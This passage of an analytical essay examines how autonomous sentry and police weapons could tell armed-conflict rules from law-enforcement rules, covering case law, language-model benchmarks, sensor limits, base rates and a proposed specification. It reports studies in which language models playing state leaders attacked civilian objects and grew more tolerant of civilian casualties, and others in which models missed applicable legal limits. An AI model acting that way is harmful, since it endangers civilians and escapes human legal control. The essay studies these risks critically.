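Unlike a remote-controlled weapon, an autonomous one can still work when a human would be too slow or the radio link fails. Heyns imagined a hostage-taker who is exposed for a split second, too briefly for a police sniper to react. A weapon with facial recognition could fire in that instant. Brehm leaves open whether this would be lawful, because humans would already have identified the hostage-taker as the target, confined the weapon to one place for a short time and kept constant watch, so that only the timing of the shot would be left to the machine.

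A harder case is a gunman killing children in a school while a police robot inside has lost contact with its operators. If nobody has identified the gunman, the robot would have to look for someone who fits a profile, and the person holding a gun might be a plain-clothes officer or a teacher who has taken the gun from him. If the police have identified him and only the link has failed, the case is much closer to Heyns's. An exception for that situation would be defensible, but it would not justify sending out a robot to look for anyone who seemed dangerous.

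### Dallas and San Francisco

Police have already used a robot to kill, though not an autonomous one. In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives and detonated them beside him. An article published by the Future of Life Institute argues that such a remote-controlled device raises no special legal difficulty because a human controls it throughout. It compares the command to detonate the bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger.

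That is correct about who was responsible, but Dallas shows that using an expendable machine does not necessarily lead to restraint. The police chief said other options would have put his officers in grave danger. The robot removed the danger of approaching Johnson, and the police used it to deliver a bomb. Killing him was a last resort only if the officers could not safely have pulled back and waited.

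In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted to let the city's police use robots for lethal force when lives were at imminent risk and other options were inadequate. A week later, after public protest, the board reversed the decision and barred such use for the time being. This policy also concerned machines under human control. In 2025, Human Rights Watch still described the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement as expected rather than established.

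### Stopping people without killing them

If the main objection to autonomous weapons in policing is that they kill, a machine that stops people without killing them should be much easier to justify. Manufacturers have promoted this idea for years. Brehm describes patrol robots advertised for intercepting intruders and a "RiotBot" that can fire more than 700 rounds of pepper powder a minute. In a US Air Force demonstration in 2004, a robot called Scout disabled an intruder with pepper spray after he refused to obey its controller.

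Brehm argues that less-lethal autonomous weapons need essentially the same individual human control as lethal ones. What matters in law is the effect of force on a person, whatever the manufacturer calls the weapon. In *Ataykaya v Turkey* (2014), a tear-gas grenade killed a demonstrator, and the European Court described firing it as both "lethal" and "potentially lethal" force. A dose of pepper spray that only hurts one person may be dangerous to someone with asthma. A deaf person may not hear an order to stop, and a blind person cannot see a warning light.

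Stopping someone also interferes with their freedom of movement, and holding them even briefly can count as depriving them of liberty. A state that detains a person as a security threat must show that this particular person is one. In *Gahramanov v Azerbaijan* (2013), border officers held an airline passenger because of a mistake in a database, and the Court found that they had not deprived him of liberty. Brehm notes that a human official had corrected the error in time. A machine working from the same database might have kept holding him.

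Brehm's requirement is persuasive for chemicals, electric shocks and projectiles, but it seems too strict for the mildest measures. A locked gate stops everyone without a key, and nobody thinks a human must consider each person who pushes against it. A robot that blocks a doorway, switches on a light and calls a guard is similar. The person can walk away, and a mistake delays them by a few minutes. If the robot sprays, shocks or traps someone, it may injure or unlawfully detain them before anyone can correct the mistake. A police force could therefore reasonably let a machine detect people, warn them and block their path by itself, but an officer should decide whether to use force against someone's body or hold them.

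## Could a system tell which law applies?

A machine meant to work under both sets of rules needs a way to determine which one applies. That depends on whether there is an armed conflict, whether the particular use of force is part of it, who the target is, and how much control the state has over the situation. A camera can help establish some of these facts but is hardly any help with the rest.

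| Question | What a sensor could detect | What people must supply | What lawyers still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an armed conflict? | Explosions, gunfire and damage nearby | Casualties across the country, how the armed group is organised | How much violence and organisation are enough, and whether a conflict follows a fighter abroad |
| Is this use of force part of it? | When, where and at what the weapon fires | Why someone switched the weapon on | When an attack with such a weapon begins and ends |
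| Who is the person? | A rifle, a uniform, movements, perhaps a face | The person's role in an armed group | Who counts as a fighter, and how much doubt protects a person |
| How much control does the state have? | The position of nearby troops and vehicles | Whether police could make an arrest, and at what risk | Whether control matters at all for a fighter |

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a guard post at a military camp. A wide-area sensor detects movement and sorts it into broad categories, such as a fast-moving vehicle or a group of people. Cameras zoom in, and software rates the threat and recommends countermeasures to an officer, who decides. The paper presents a design rather than test results. Even if the system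 worked perfectly, it would show only what people near the camp were doing, not whether the country was at war.

A government could enter whether a conflict exists as a setting, since wars rarely begin or end within an hour. But the setting can go out of date. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that people using autonomous weapons can decide to use force further in advance, based on assumptions about what the circumstances will be at the time of the attack. The weapons can also operate without a radio link, so if one loses contact on Monday and the parties make peace on Tuesday, it will still be set for war. The government may also have misjudged from the start whether a conflict existed, as the US administration probably did with the drug boats.

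Identity is harder to establish because a camera records only a few moments of a person's life, too little to show a continuous role in an armed group. Facial recognition could match a man to a list of known fighters, but the match would be only as reliable as the intelligence used to compile the list.

### The belligerent nexus

The link between a use of force and the conflict, which Brehm calls the "belligerent nexus", depends least on what sensors can detect. Hostilities rules govern a weapon's force only if people intend that force to support one party to the conflict by harming another. A soldier in uniform who shoots a neighbour over a debt during a civil war is not conducting hostilities.

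The Yugoslavia tribunal had to decide when a crime was linked closely enough to a conflict to violate IHL. It considered several factors, none conclusive on its own, including whether the perpetrator was a combatant, whether the victim belonged to the other side, and whether the act served the goal of a military campaign.

For an autonomous weapon, Brehm looks mainly at why someone activated it. If a commander activated it to fight the enemy, lawyers can presume that its later shots are linked to the armed conflict. They cannot presume this for a gun that the authorities activated to guard a power plant, a prison or a border, and law-enforcement rules continue to govern its use.

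This is a workable starting point because a person can record the purpose in advance, so the machine doesn't have to infer it. It works less well for a gun that serves two purposes. Suppose an army installs a gun at a fuel depot to stop thieves, and one night thirty insurgents attack the depot with mortars. The army can still show that its shots at the insurgents were part of the conflict, since Brehm says only that no one may presume this. But the gun is still set for thieves, and someone has to notice that the situation has changed.

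A commander who activates an autonomous weapon for combat faces a different difficulty, because lawyers disagree about when an attack with it begins. The drafters of Additional Protocol I reportedly thought that an attack with a mine occurs when the mine directly endangers someone. If the same applies to an autonomous weapon, each selection of a target could count as a separate attack, and commanders would have to control each one so closely that the weapon would have little autonomy left. On a wider view, a single attack begins at activation and covers everyone who might match the target profile. The commander would then launch it without knowing how many people it might strike, or where. Brehm therefore insists that commanders limit each attack in space and time.

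In Brehm's argument, people must control the weapon closely enough for its shots to count as their way of fighting. But if they also control the place and the people in it well enough to use graded force, law-enforcement rules apply instead. Brehm's second claim relies on the control test, which most experts at the ICRC's 2012 meeting rejected.

Brehm starts from the premise that weapons do not make legal determinations themselves, and concludes that people must stay able to determine which rules govern and to adapt in time. Language models now routinely answer legal questions, so the premise needs checking.

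### What language models can do

No published study appears to test whether an AI model can choose between hostilities rules and law-enforcement rules. Researchers have tested related skills, but mostly on older models, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

Models do well at recalling military rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the US military's law-of-war manual, training material on rules of engagement, and ethics regulation. Average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. The models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality under uncertainty. The questions did not involve uncertain sensor readings or an enemy trying to deceive the model.

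One of the sample questions also presupposes that military rules apply. In it, a unit acting in self-defence faces hostile intent and must decide how much force to use. The correct answer, from US rules of engagement, is that the force may exceed the intensity of the hostile act, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not exceed what is required. Keeping force to the absolute minimum regardless of the mission is marked wrong, though for a police officer that answer would be much closer to the law. A model could therefore score 100% on such a test and still apply military rules to a situation governed by policing rules.

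Human rights law seems to be harder for models. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios, had human rights lawyers and other professionals annotate them, and asked models to reason through them and propose remedies. The models' overall scores ranged from 33.9% to 57.7%. The gap between the two tests does not measure how much better models know military law, because these scenarios cover human rights in general, not just the use of force, and the format is more demanding than multiple choice.

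In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks closer to battlefield decisions. They gave nine models 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945 and asked what to do. Three military lawyers wrote checklists for scoring the answers. The best model complied with IHL in 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied, and the worst in 31%. Most violations occurred because a model failed to notice that a legal limit applied, which suggests that a system might also fail to notice a change in which law applies.

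Li and colleagues also scored the tactical quality of the decisions. All nine models did best in wars between states and worst in "hybrid" conflicts, with the best model's score falling from 0.93 to 0.75 out of 1. Hybrid conflicts resemble mixed settings more than conventional wars do, but only 12 scenarios were hybrid, and the score did not measure whether the model had chosen the right body of law. Another weakness is that the three AI models that applied the lawyers' checklists were also among the nine being tested.

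Speed was a problem for models small enough to run on a weapon. On a powerful laptop, the fastest took about 17 seconds per decision. A car at 90 kilometres an hour travels more than 400 metres in that time. Li and colleagues had compressed that model to make it faster, which cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Better chips will shorten the delay, but reasoning step by step before answering adds to it, and the models that did so committed fewer violations.

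A model may know a rule and still not follow it. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians, and most of the models refused more than 90%. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models play the leaders of countries in 90 simulated crises and choose their own actions, without asking them for anything unlawful. All three attacked civilian objects, with violation rates between 16.7% and 66.7%, and their tolerance for civilian casualties rose as the crises went on. Drinkall cautions that these results do not predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. Still, a refusal test measures whether a model recognises an obviously illegal request, which a system at a guard post would rarely receive.

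The closest study to the choice between war and policing is *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026), though it did not involve weapons. It tested how well models could sort written reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into six types, including battles, riots, protests and violence against civilians. It compared the models' answers for 1,000 events from each country with those of a widely used conflict database. Four small general-purpose models were right 62% to 79% of the time, and two models trained on African conflict data were right 94% to 97% of the time.

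Those two scores suggest that a specialised system can learn to tell a battle from a riot, at least in tests. But the database's categories are not legal ones. A "battle" between two criminal gangs may not be part of an armed conflict, and a fighter in a riot may still be a lawful target. Wording also affected the results. Adding phrases that cast doubt on one side's legitimacy changed up to two-thirds of a general-purpose model's answers for Cameroon. The specialised models' answers mostly stayed the same, but these models still treated the two sides differently. In Nigeria, they labelled state forces' actions legitimate 36.5% more often than those of armed groups in the same tactical situation. A system that favours the state in this way could too readily classify soldiers' use of force as a lawful attack.

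In all these tests, someone had already described the scene in words. The choice between "a gunman" and "a man carrying something long" may partly settle the legal question before the model reads the report.

### What machines can see

An autonomous weapon would have to start from images, and even finding people in aerial images is difficult. The 2025 survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* reports that two standard detection systems performed 30% and 50% worse on aerial photographs than on ground-level ones.

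*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast model trained on 1,700 drone images. It scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of detection accuracy, and even in the best condition it missed about a third of the objects. The researchers made the "thermal" and "night vision" images by recolouring ordinary photographs, so the test does not show how the model would handle real heat readings.

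The model's categories are more revealing than its scores, because greater accuracy would not correct a label that misstates the law. The model could label things as artillery, missiles, radars, rocket launchers, tanks, vehicles or soldiers. It had no category for civilians, so if it detected a farmer at all, the only human label it could apply was "soldier". A system described in *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (2016) labelled anyone with a gun a "probable terrorist" and anyone without one a civilian. Its designers acknowledged that it could not tell an armed serviceman from an armed stranger. It would also have labelled an unarmed insurgent commander a civilian and a shopkeeper guarding his shop with a gun a probable terrorist.

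There also appears to be no published test of how reliably machines recognise surrender, although both laws forbid killing someone who has clearly given up. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) argues that machines could learn basic signs of surrender, but its demonstration involved finding red crosses on tents and trucks. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that weapons identify surrendering and wounded people from video, and acknowledges that the weapons would have to distinguish these people from soldiers lying in ambush.

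Gestures are ambiguous too. In *FR-GESTURE* (2026), a set of images for training robots that assist rescue workers, raised hands mean "I need help". The people in the images stood one to seven metres from the camera. A guard gun would have to classify the same gesture at perhaps 300 metres, possibly at night, when the person may be surrendering, asking for help or waving to a friend.

### How well do people do?

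People also misjudge who is a fighter, even after watching them for hours. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber attacked Kabul airport, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. They believed the driver worked for the Islamic State and had loaded explosives. Their missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers they had taken for explosives held water.

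Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that it had not violated the law. He blamed mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication. Once the team had decided the car was a threat, they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss in real time.

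A machine might have noticed the child, but it could still have made the team's main error. The team started from intelligence about a white Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul, and a machine given the same intelligence could have followed the same car. We can't estimate from this strike how often human teams make such errors, because the public hears mostly about the disasters. But the strike shows that a team can apply the wrong law without making a legal mistake. The team applied hostilities rules because they mistakenly thought Ahmadi was an attacker.

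### Five fighters among a thousand people

Accuracy figures can be misleading when fighters are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people approach a military post over several days and five of them are fighters. A classifier flags 95% of fighters (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of civilians (its specificity). It will flag about five fighters and about 50 of the 995 civilians, so only about one in eleven of the people it flags is a fighter.

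The same classifier gives very different results in other places.

| Illustrative setting | Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged people who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post on an ordinary day | 5 | About 5 | About 50 | 9% |
| A town where an armed group is active | 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| An assault on a trench | 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |

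IHL presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that only substantial doubt counts. Even by that standard, a 91% chance that someone is a civilian is substantial doubt on any reasonable reading. A flag from this classifier could therefore never be enough to justify an attack at the post, even though its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate.

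For nine out of ten flagged people to be fighters, the specificity would have to rise to about 99.95%, or one false alarm for every 2,000 civilians. A second classifier of the same quality would help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Both would then flag about seven people, four or five of them fighters. But two systems given the same blurred image of a man with a shovel are likely to make the same mistake.

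Engineers also cannot calculate these odds without knowing roughly how many fighters to expect, and in a mixed setting that number can change within minutes. A classifier would look excellent when tested in the trench, but if the army then moved it unchanged to the post, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Even a correct flag would not by itself authorise killing under law-enforcement rules.

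### Would better AI solve the problem?

Better AI would reduce the factual errors. It could detect people more reliably, track a car without fatigue, and detect a child in the corner of the screen. A good model could also list the facts that matter under each test and identify any that are missing. In Kabul, a system that kept listing what else the containers might hold could have saved ten lives.

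Better sensor data would not settle the legal disagreements. The ICRC's experts all had the same facts about the fighter asleep at home and still split over whether the army could attack him.

This also makes the choice between the two laws hard to test, because a benchmark needs an answer key. When reviewers disagreed about an item in their sample, Johns and colleagues removed it. That is sensible when testing whether models know the rules, but it excludes the kind of case that divided the ICRC's experts. Researchers could still build a useful test from settled cases, such as a soldier in a trench, a shoplifter, or a fighter shooting from inside a riot, then change one fact at a time and check whether the model changed its answer only when the law required it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a similar method, swapping which country is the aggressor in otherwise identical scenarios. Such a test could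 identify models unfit to choose the governing law, but passing it would show only that a model could handle the easy cases.

A government could avoid the disagreement by programming the machine with one position, such as applying the status test everywhere. The machine could then be entirely consistent, perhaps more so than soldiers. Soldiers also have to follow their government's view of the law, so legal uncertainty is not an objection to machines alone. But the government, not the machine, would have decided which law applies. If a court later preferred the control test, every weapon with that setting would have been making the same mistake.

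Brehm similarly argues that lawful use depends critically on wide agreement about which law applies and what it requires, as well as on better algorithms and sensors. Giving a system more context does not remove the need for that agreement, because people must first agree on which parts of the context matter. For example, a machine can measure that the nearest police station is two kilometres from the sleeping man's house, but it cannot determine whether that distance matters in law.

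Even a system that always identified the governing law correctly might not be allowed to make that decision. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac found that states and experts may understand IHL in two ways. Some may see it as a set of limits on effects, so that an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the effects are lawful. Others may think it also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. On the first view, a system could be trusted to decide which law applies if it did so as reliably as a good military lawyer, but on the second, a person would still have to decide.

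## What would have to be specified for a system that works under both laws?

Whether a person or a machine decides which law applies, someone has to turn both laws into instructions that a machine can follow. Armies already turn them into instructions for soldiers in rules of engagement, which are a command's orders on when and how its troops may use force. These rules are a good starting point for a machine, but they leave out much that soldiers already know.

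### How armies write the rules for soldiers

US Army lawyers explain the American system in the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020). The standing rules date from 2005 and are partly secret, but the main definitions are public. The rules let troops fire on someone because of what that person does or because of the force they belong to.

In the rules on conduct, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, including force that directly impedes the mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. The rules on membership apply once a competent authority declares a force hostile. Troops may then attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, except those who are surrendering or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness.

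These would not work as the two modes, with declared hostile forces under hostilities rules and everyone else under law-enforcement rules, because the tests for hostile act and hostile intent are looser than human rights law. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate under the American definition, whereas the UN commission on the Gaza protests measured imminence in seconds. American troops should try to calm a situation if there is time, but the rules do not require it. A machine that applied the definition of hostile intent perfectly could therefore shoot people whom human rights law protects.

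Declarations can also be too broad. According to *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations* (2015), a declared hostile force must cover only the fighting forces of a party to the conflict, not its political leaders or civilian employees. If a commander entered the name of a whole organisation, a machine might treat those leaders and employees as targets too.

The United States has standing rules, separate from its rules of engagement, for law-enforcement and security duties at its bases, including bases abroad unless the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. The rules of engagement normally cover protecting troops abroad from attack. A soldier at the gate of an overseas base may therefore need one set of rules for stopping a thief and another for repelling a raid.

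The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers numbered rules that any country can use, in separate series for self-defence, targeting in armed conflict, helping civil authorities and controlling crowds. A commander can pick rules from several series for one operation, and soldiers then have to decide which rules apply to the people they face.

American troops also use escalation of force at checkpoints to find out what a driver intends. The *Operational Law Handbook* warns that this is much harder for convoys and foot patrols, which cannot prepare the site in advance. A fixed sentry gun is therefore easier to specify than a robot that moves through a town.

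Commanders usually summarise the rules on a pocket card. The handbook recommends short sentences with few qualifications, and advises against restating the law of armed conflict in the rules. Its lawyers accept that nobody reads a card in a crisis, so soldiers rehearse with role players. The role players may start with insults, go on to spitting and end with a knife or gun. Mark Martins, a US Army lawyer, argued in the Military Law Review in 1994 that soldiers under stress need this kind of training more than detailed legislation.

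The card can be short because the soldier already knows not to shoot a man with his hands up, so an engineer who encoded only the card would leave that rule out.

### Attempts to encode the rules

The best-known early attempt is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, began to design in the 2000s with US Army funding. It is a software filter between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes attacks. It allows an attack only if at least one rule requires it and no rule forbids it. It then looks for a weapon and firing position that would cause less civilian harm, and blocks the attack if the expected harm is still too high. In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

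Blocking every attack that lacks positive authority is a sensible design. But Arkin's governor relied on other software to identify fighters, and its rules came from the law of war and rules of engagement. Brehm notes that Arkin endorsed basing force on the threat a person poses instead of their status, which is closer to policing. Even so, the governor had no separate step for determining whether a situation was war or policing.

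In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) used language models to run a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, drones and ground robots. Their system compares the wording of each command with a list of operational rules and retrieves the three closest matches. A language model writes a plan using those rules, and a second check approves or rejects it. The rules include verifying the identity of a vehicle's occupants before escalating, and falling back on "defensive monitoring" if intent is ambiguous.

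The best of four small models succeeded in all ten test missions, while the worst failed every mission in which an unknown vehicle approached. The system has two weaknesses that would matter for a weapon. The same model writes and checks the plan, with different instructions for each task, so it may repeat its own mistakes. The system also retrieves rules by similar wording, so it could miss the most important one. For example, a rule about surrender shares few words with "an unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate". The rules also have no separate modes for hostilities and law enforcement.

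*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal layer around AI systems in general. A register would link each system to a legally responsible person, and software would check each act against machine-readable clauses before the system carried it out. A clause could bring in the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. For defence, the paper suggests encoding rules of engagement and the commander's intent as such clauses, and requiring several officers to approve some engagements. It leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

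The proposal is more useful for establishing who gave an order than for deciding what the law requires. A clause can incorporate current court decisions, but these may not settle whether an army may attack a fighter asleep at home if it could arrest him. Israel's Supreme Court requires arrest when it is a workable alternative, but it took this condition from Israeli law, and lawyers still dispute whether IHL contains it. Another country's government would have to decide whether to require arrest in such cases before anyone could write the clause.

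*Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2024) goes further and proposes regulating military AI through rules of engagement. This is practical because commanders already know how to write these rules and change them during an operation. But the framework would need to include the law that the card leaves out.

### What the specification must fix

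The mode should apply to a particular use of force, not to the whole machine, because a single switch can't deal with fighters who shoot from inside a riot. An order to apply wartime rules should name an officer, a target or group of targets, an area and an end time. Everyone and everything not covered by the order would stay under law-enforcement rules.

The area and the period have to be small because, in the ICRC's view, the law requires a commander who activates the weapon to ensure that every possible strike within them would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes. An officer can plausibly do this for an empty field over the next 15 minutes, but not for a town over the next week.

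The specification must then set conditions for each kind of force. In law-enforcement mode, the conditions could let the machine switch on a light or lower a barrier by itself, but require an officer to decide before anyone uses gas or a gun. In hostilities mode, the machine would have to block the use of tear gas, because IHL bans it as a method of warfare.

Each condition needs evidence the system can measure, but a measurable rule can be a poor substitute for the legal one. *AgentSpec* (2025) tested whether a language model could write safety rules for other AI systems. For a self-driving car, the model wrote a rule that made the car stop suddenly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. A sentry gun's designers could make the same mistake by replacing "imminent threat to life" with "anyone within 50 metres of the wall".

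The events that end hostilities mode need the same detail:

| Event | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| A crowd or other civilians enter the area | Stop firing at people until an officer gives a new order for a particular target |
| Someone surrenders or lies wounded | Stop firing at that person and anyone it cannot reliably tell apart from them, and alert an officer |
| Friendly troops gain control of the area | Return to law-enforcement mode |
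| The link to the responsible officer fails | Stop firing at people, alert the guards, and keep watching and recording |
| The order's time runs out | Return to law-enforcement mode unless the officer issues a new order |

Some of these limits are stricter than the law requires. A fighter in a crowd remains a lawful target, and most of the ICRC's experts denied that control over an area changes which rules govern. But a commander may impose stricter limits, and these also reduce the harm if the weapon mistakes one person for another.

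When it is unclear which law applies, the system should default to law-enforcement mode, with humans controlling any lethal force. In 2014, Alex Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca suggested programming a robot to follow human rights law whenever the governing law was unclear, or deploying it only where one law clearly applied. Brehm replied that it may not be possible to program whole bodies of law, that human rights law is not always more protective, and that even a restricted deployment needs people to notice when the situation changes. The default therefore has to include IHL's limits too, and a person has to monitor the situation for changes.

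That person needs enough time and information to take over. The US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating it. For a system with two modes, the screen should show the current mode, who set it, where it applies and when it ends. If nobody answers the system's request for a decision, as will often happen when one officer supervises 20 guns, the system must treat silence as a refusal.

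The system should keep the raw sensor data, each change of mode, the officer's orders, the warnings it gave, and the software version for investigators. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac treat the ability to trace a weapon's effects back to people as a condition of using it lawfully. A list of shots alone would not show whether the person fired at had heard the warning. The army should also send a copy of these records to a body outside the unit's control, since in the *Jaloud* case the Dutch authorities withheld a list of who had fired.

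### How confident would the system have to be?

An engineer may want to express "doubt" as a number. Suppose a system estimates the probability, *p*, that hostilities rules govern a use of force. Let *U* be the harm from wrongly using hostilities mode, and *W* the harm from wrongly withholding it.

If the system uses hostilities mode, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *U*. If it withholds that mode, the expected cost is *p* × *W*. Hostilities mode has the lower expected cost when:

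(1 − *p*) × *U* < *p* × *W*

Adding *p* × *U* to both sides gives *U* < *p* × (*U* + *W*), so:

*p* > *U* / (*U* + *W*)

Suppose wrongly using hostilities mode is 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. Then the system needs more than 99% confidence (*p* > 0.99) to use that mode. The cut-off would be 90% if the first mistake were nine times as bad as the second, and 99.9% if it were 999 times as bad.

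The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the assumption behind a chosen cut-off, and this may be its best use. An engineer who sets the cut-off at 90% has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that wrongly applying the law of war is only nine times as bad as wrongly applying the law of policing. Writing down the formula at least lets a lawyer see that assumption and object to it.

But the formula does not give legal permission to kill. At exactly 99% confidence, a system that made 300 such decisions would be wrong about three times. In *McCann*, the European Court excused soldiers who had good reason for a mistaken belief. It did not approve a policy that accepts a predictable number of wrongful deaths in exchange for a military benefit. Human rights law requires a justification for each person the state kills, so being right in the other cases does not justify the mistaken killings.

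IHL lets an attacker weigh civilian deaths against military advantage only when those deaths would be a side effect of attacking a lawful target. The attacker may not aim at a probable civilian, however large the possible gain. Some military lawyers would accept less certainty when waiting is very dangerous, which brings IHL somewhat closer to the formula. But the rule on doubt still depends on what a reasonable attacker believes about the target, not on which error would do less harm.

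Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar trade-off in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would have been using the innocent passengers' lives as a means of saving others. The decision shows why lower expected harm may not be a legal defence, but it does not settle the sentry's case, because it rests on German law and concerned people whom everyone knew to be innocent.

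The number could also be wrong, since a system that reports 99% confidence may be right only 80% of the time in an unfamiliar town. A cut-off can sensibly stop a system from recommending hostilities mode on weak evidence, but passing it should allow the system only to alert an officer.

### Delay, flipping and provocation

Any change of mode takes time. In tests by Solanki and colleagues, commands took an average of 4.2 seconds to complete with the fastest model and 6.8 seconds with the slowest. Their system also queued a second alert until it had finished handling the first. This keeps events in order, but a weapon can't delay its response to a surrender until it has finished checking a vehicle.

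An attacker may reach the wall if the change to hostilities mode is slow, and the gun may kill someone who has just put down a rifle if the change back is slow. The two changes therefore need different procedures. Only a named officer should be able to start hostilities mode, but the software, any guard or a broken link should be able to end it at once.

If the cut-off is 99% and the estimate moves between 98.9% and 99.1%, a simple system will change mode every few seconds, and the guards won't know which rules it is following. Engineers are familiar with this problem. A thermostat avoids it by using two temperatures, perhaps turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

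However, a thermostat-like gap between the thresholds for entering and leaving hostilities mode would be unlawful if it let the system keep firing below the confidence level its designers had considered necessary. For example, a system that recommended hostilities mode above 99% and left it only below 95% could keep firing after its confidence dropped to 96%. The gap should be above the necessary level instead. The system could leave hostilities mode whenever confidence fell to 99%, but require 99.5% for half a minute, plus a new order, before returning to it.

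An enemy who learned what makes the system change rules or hold fire would exploit it. A gunman might fire once from a crowd in the hope that the machine would start treating the crowd as a battlefield and kill people in front of cameras. Attackers might also jam the radio link, push civilians forward or fake a surrender to stop the weapon from firing before an assault. Killing or capturing an enemy by faking surrender is perfidy, which the law of war prohibits, but some attackers would do it anyway.

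The best protection is to make provocation less useful. A single sound or image, such as one shot, should not be enough to switch the gun to hostilities mode. The base must also have guards, walls and other weapons that do not depend on the gun's link, so that the army can still hold the base if the enemy jams the gun and it stops.

Which rules to keep secret is harder to settle. Armies keep many rules of engagement secret, partly so that enemies cannot exploit them, but under law-enforcement rules people need to know what they must do to avoid force. An army could publish the warning lines, signals and orders to stop, while keeping secret the evidence an officer needs before starting hostilities mode.

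### A sentry system through one day

Suppose an occupying army has a base beside a market town. Its sentry system has cameras, microphones, lights, a loudspeaker, a barrier, a tear-gas launcher, a gun, and a separate weapon that shoots down mortar rounds. A cable connects the system to an officer in the guardroom. The town has been quiet for a year, so law-enforcement rules are the default.

| Time and event | Mode | What the system may do by itself | What people do |
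|---|---|---|---|
| 09.00, market traffic passes the gate | Law-enforcement | Watch, light up signs, lower the barrier, play warnings | Guards check vehicles and decide on any force against a person |
| 13.00, about 80 people throw stones | Law-enforcement | Close the gate, warn the guards, record | An officer tries to calm the crowd and decides whether to disperse it |
| 13.40, someone fires a shot from the crowd | Law-enforcement | Estimate where the shot came from and show the officer | A soldier identifies the shooter and decides whether firing back is necessary |
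| 02.10, about 30 people attack with rifles and mortars | Hostilities, only in the empty field to the north, for 15 minutes | Track the attackers, shoot down mortar rounds, fire at a group once the officer has approved that attack | An officer starts the mode, approves each attack, watches and can stop the gun |

In the morning, a bread van drives past the first stop sign. The system lights a second sign, plays a warning in the local language and lowers the barrier, and the driver brakes late. This situation doesn't require a weapon, and good barriers protect both the guards and the driver more than a better classifier would.

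The stones at 13.00 hurt one guard. The others can move behind the wall, so shooting is not a last resort. The officer may order tear gas if the crowd becomes dangerous and milder steps fail, but only after warning people and giving them enough time to leave. The gun stays locked. If someone on a roof lifts a concrete block above a guard who cannot move, a soldier may have to shoot to save the guard's life, and the soldier makes that decision.

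A single switch would do the most harm at 13.40, when the shot is fired. The microphones place the shot near a fruit stall, but they can't show whether the shooter is a fighter, an angry shopkeeper or a boy with a firework. The officer doesn't need to settle this immediately, because under either law the soldiers may shoot someone who is firing at them if nothing less will protect them, while taking care to avoid the people nearby. Law-enforcement mode therefore gives them the authority they need, and the officer can still use gas against the rioters.

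If the shooter drops the rifle and runs into the crowd, the two laws may differ. Soldiers could still attack a known fighter under the rules for hostilities, but nobody knows who the shooter is, and firing into the crowd would endanger many others. Under the specification, the gun stays locked. The guards look for the shooter and preserve the recordings.

At 02.10, mortar rounds land inside the base, and armed groups advance from two directions across a field that the army has fenced and lit. On this new evidence, the officer starts hostilities mode for the field but excludes a row of houses to the east. The mortar defence may fire without approval for each round because it targets shells, not people, but its designers must keep its own fire from falling on the town.

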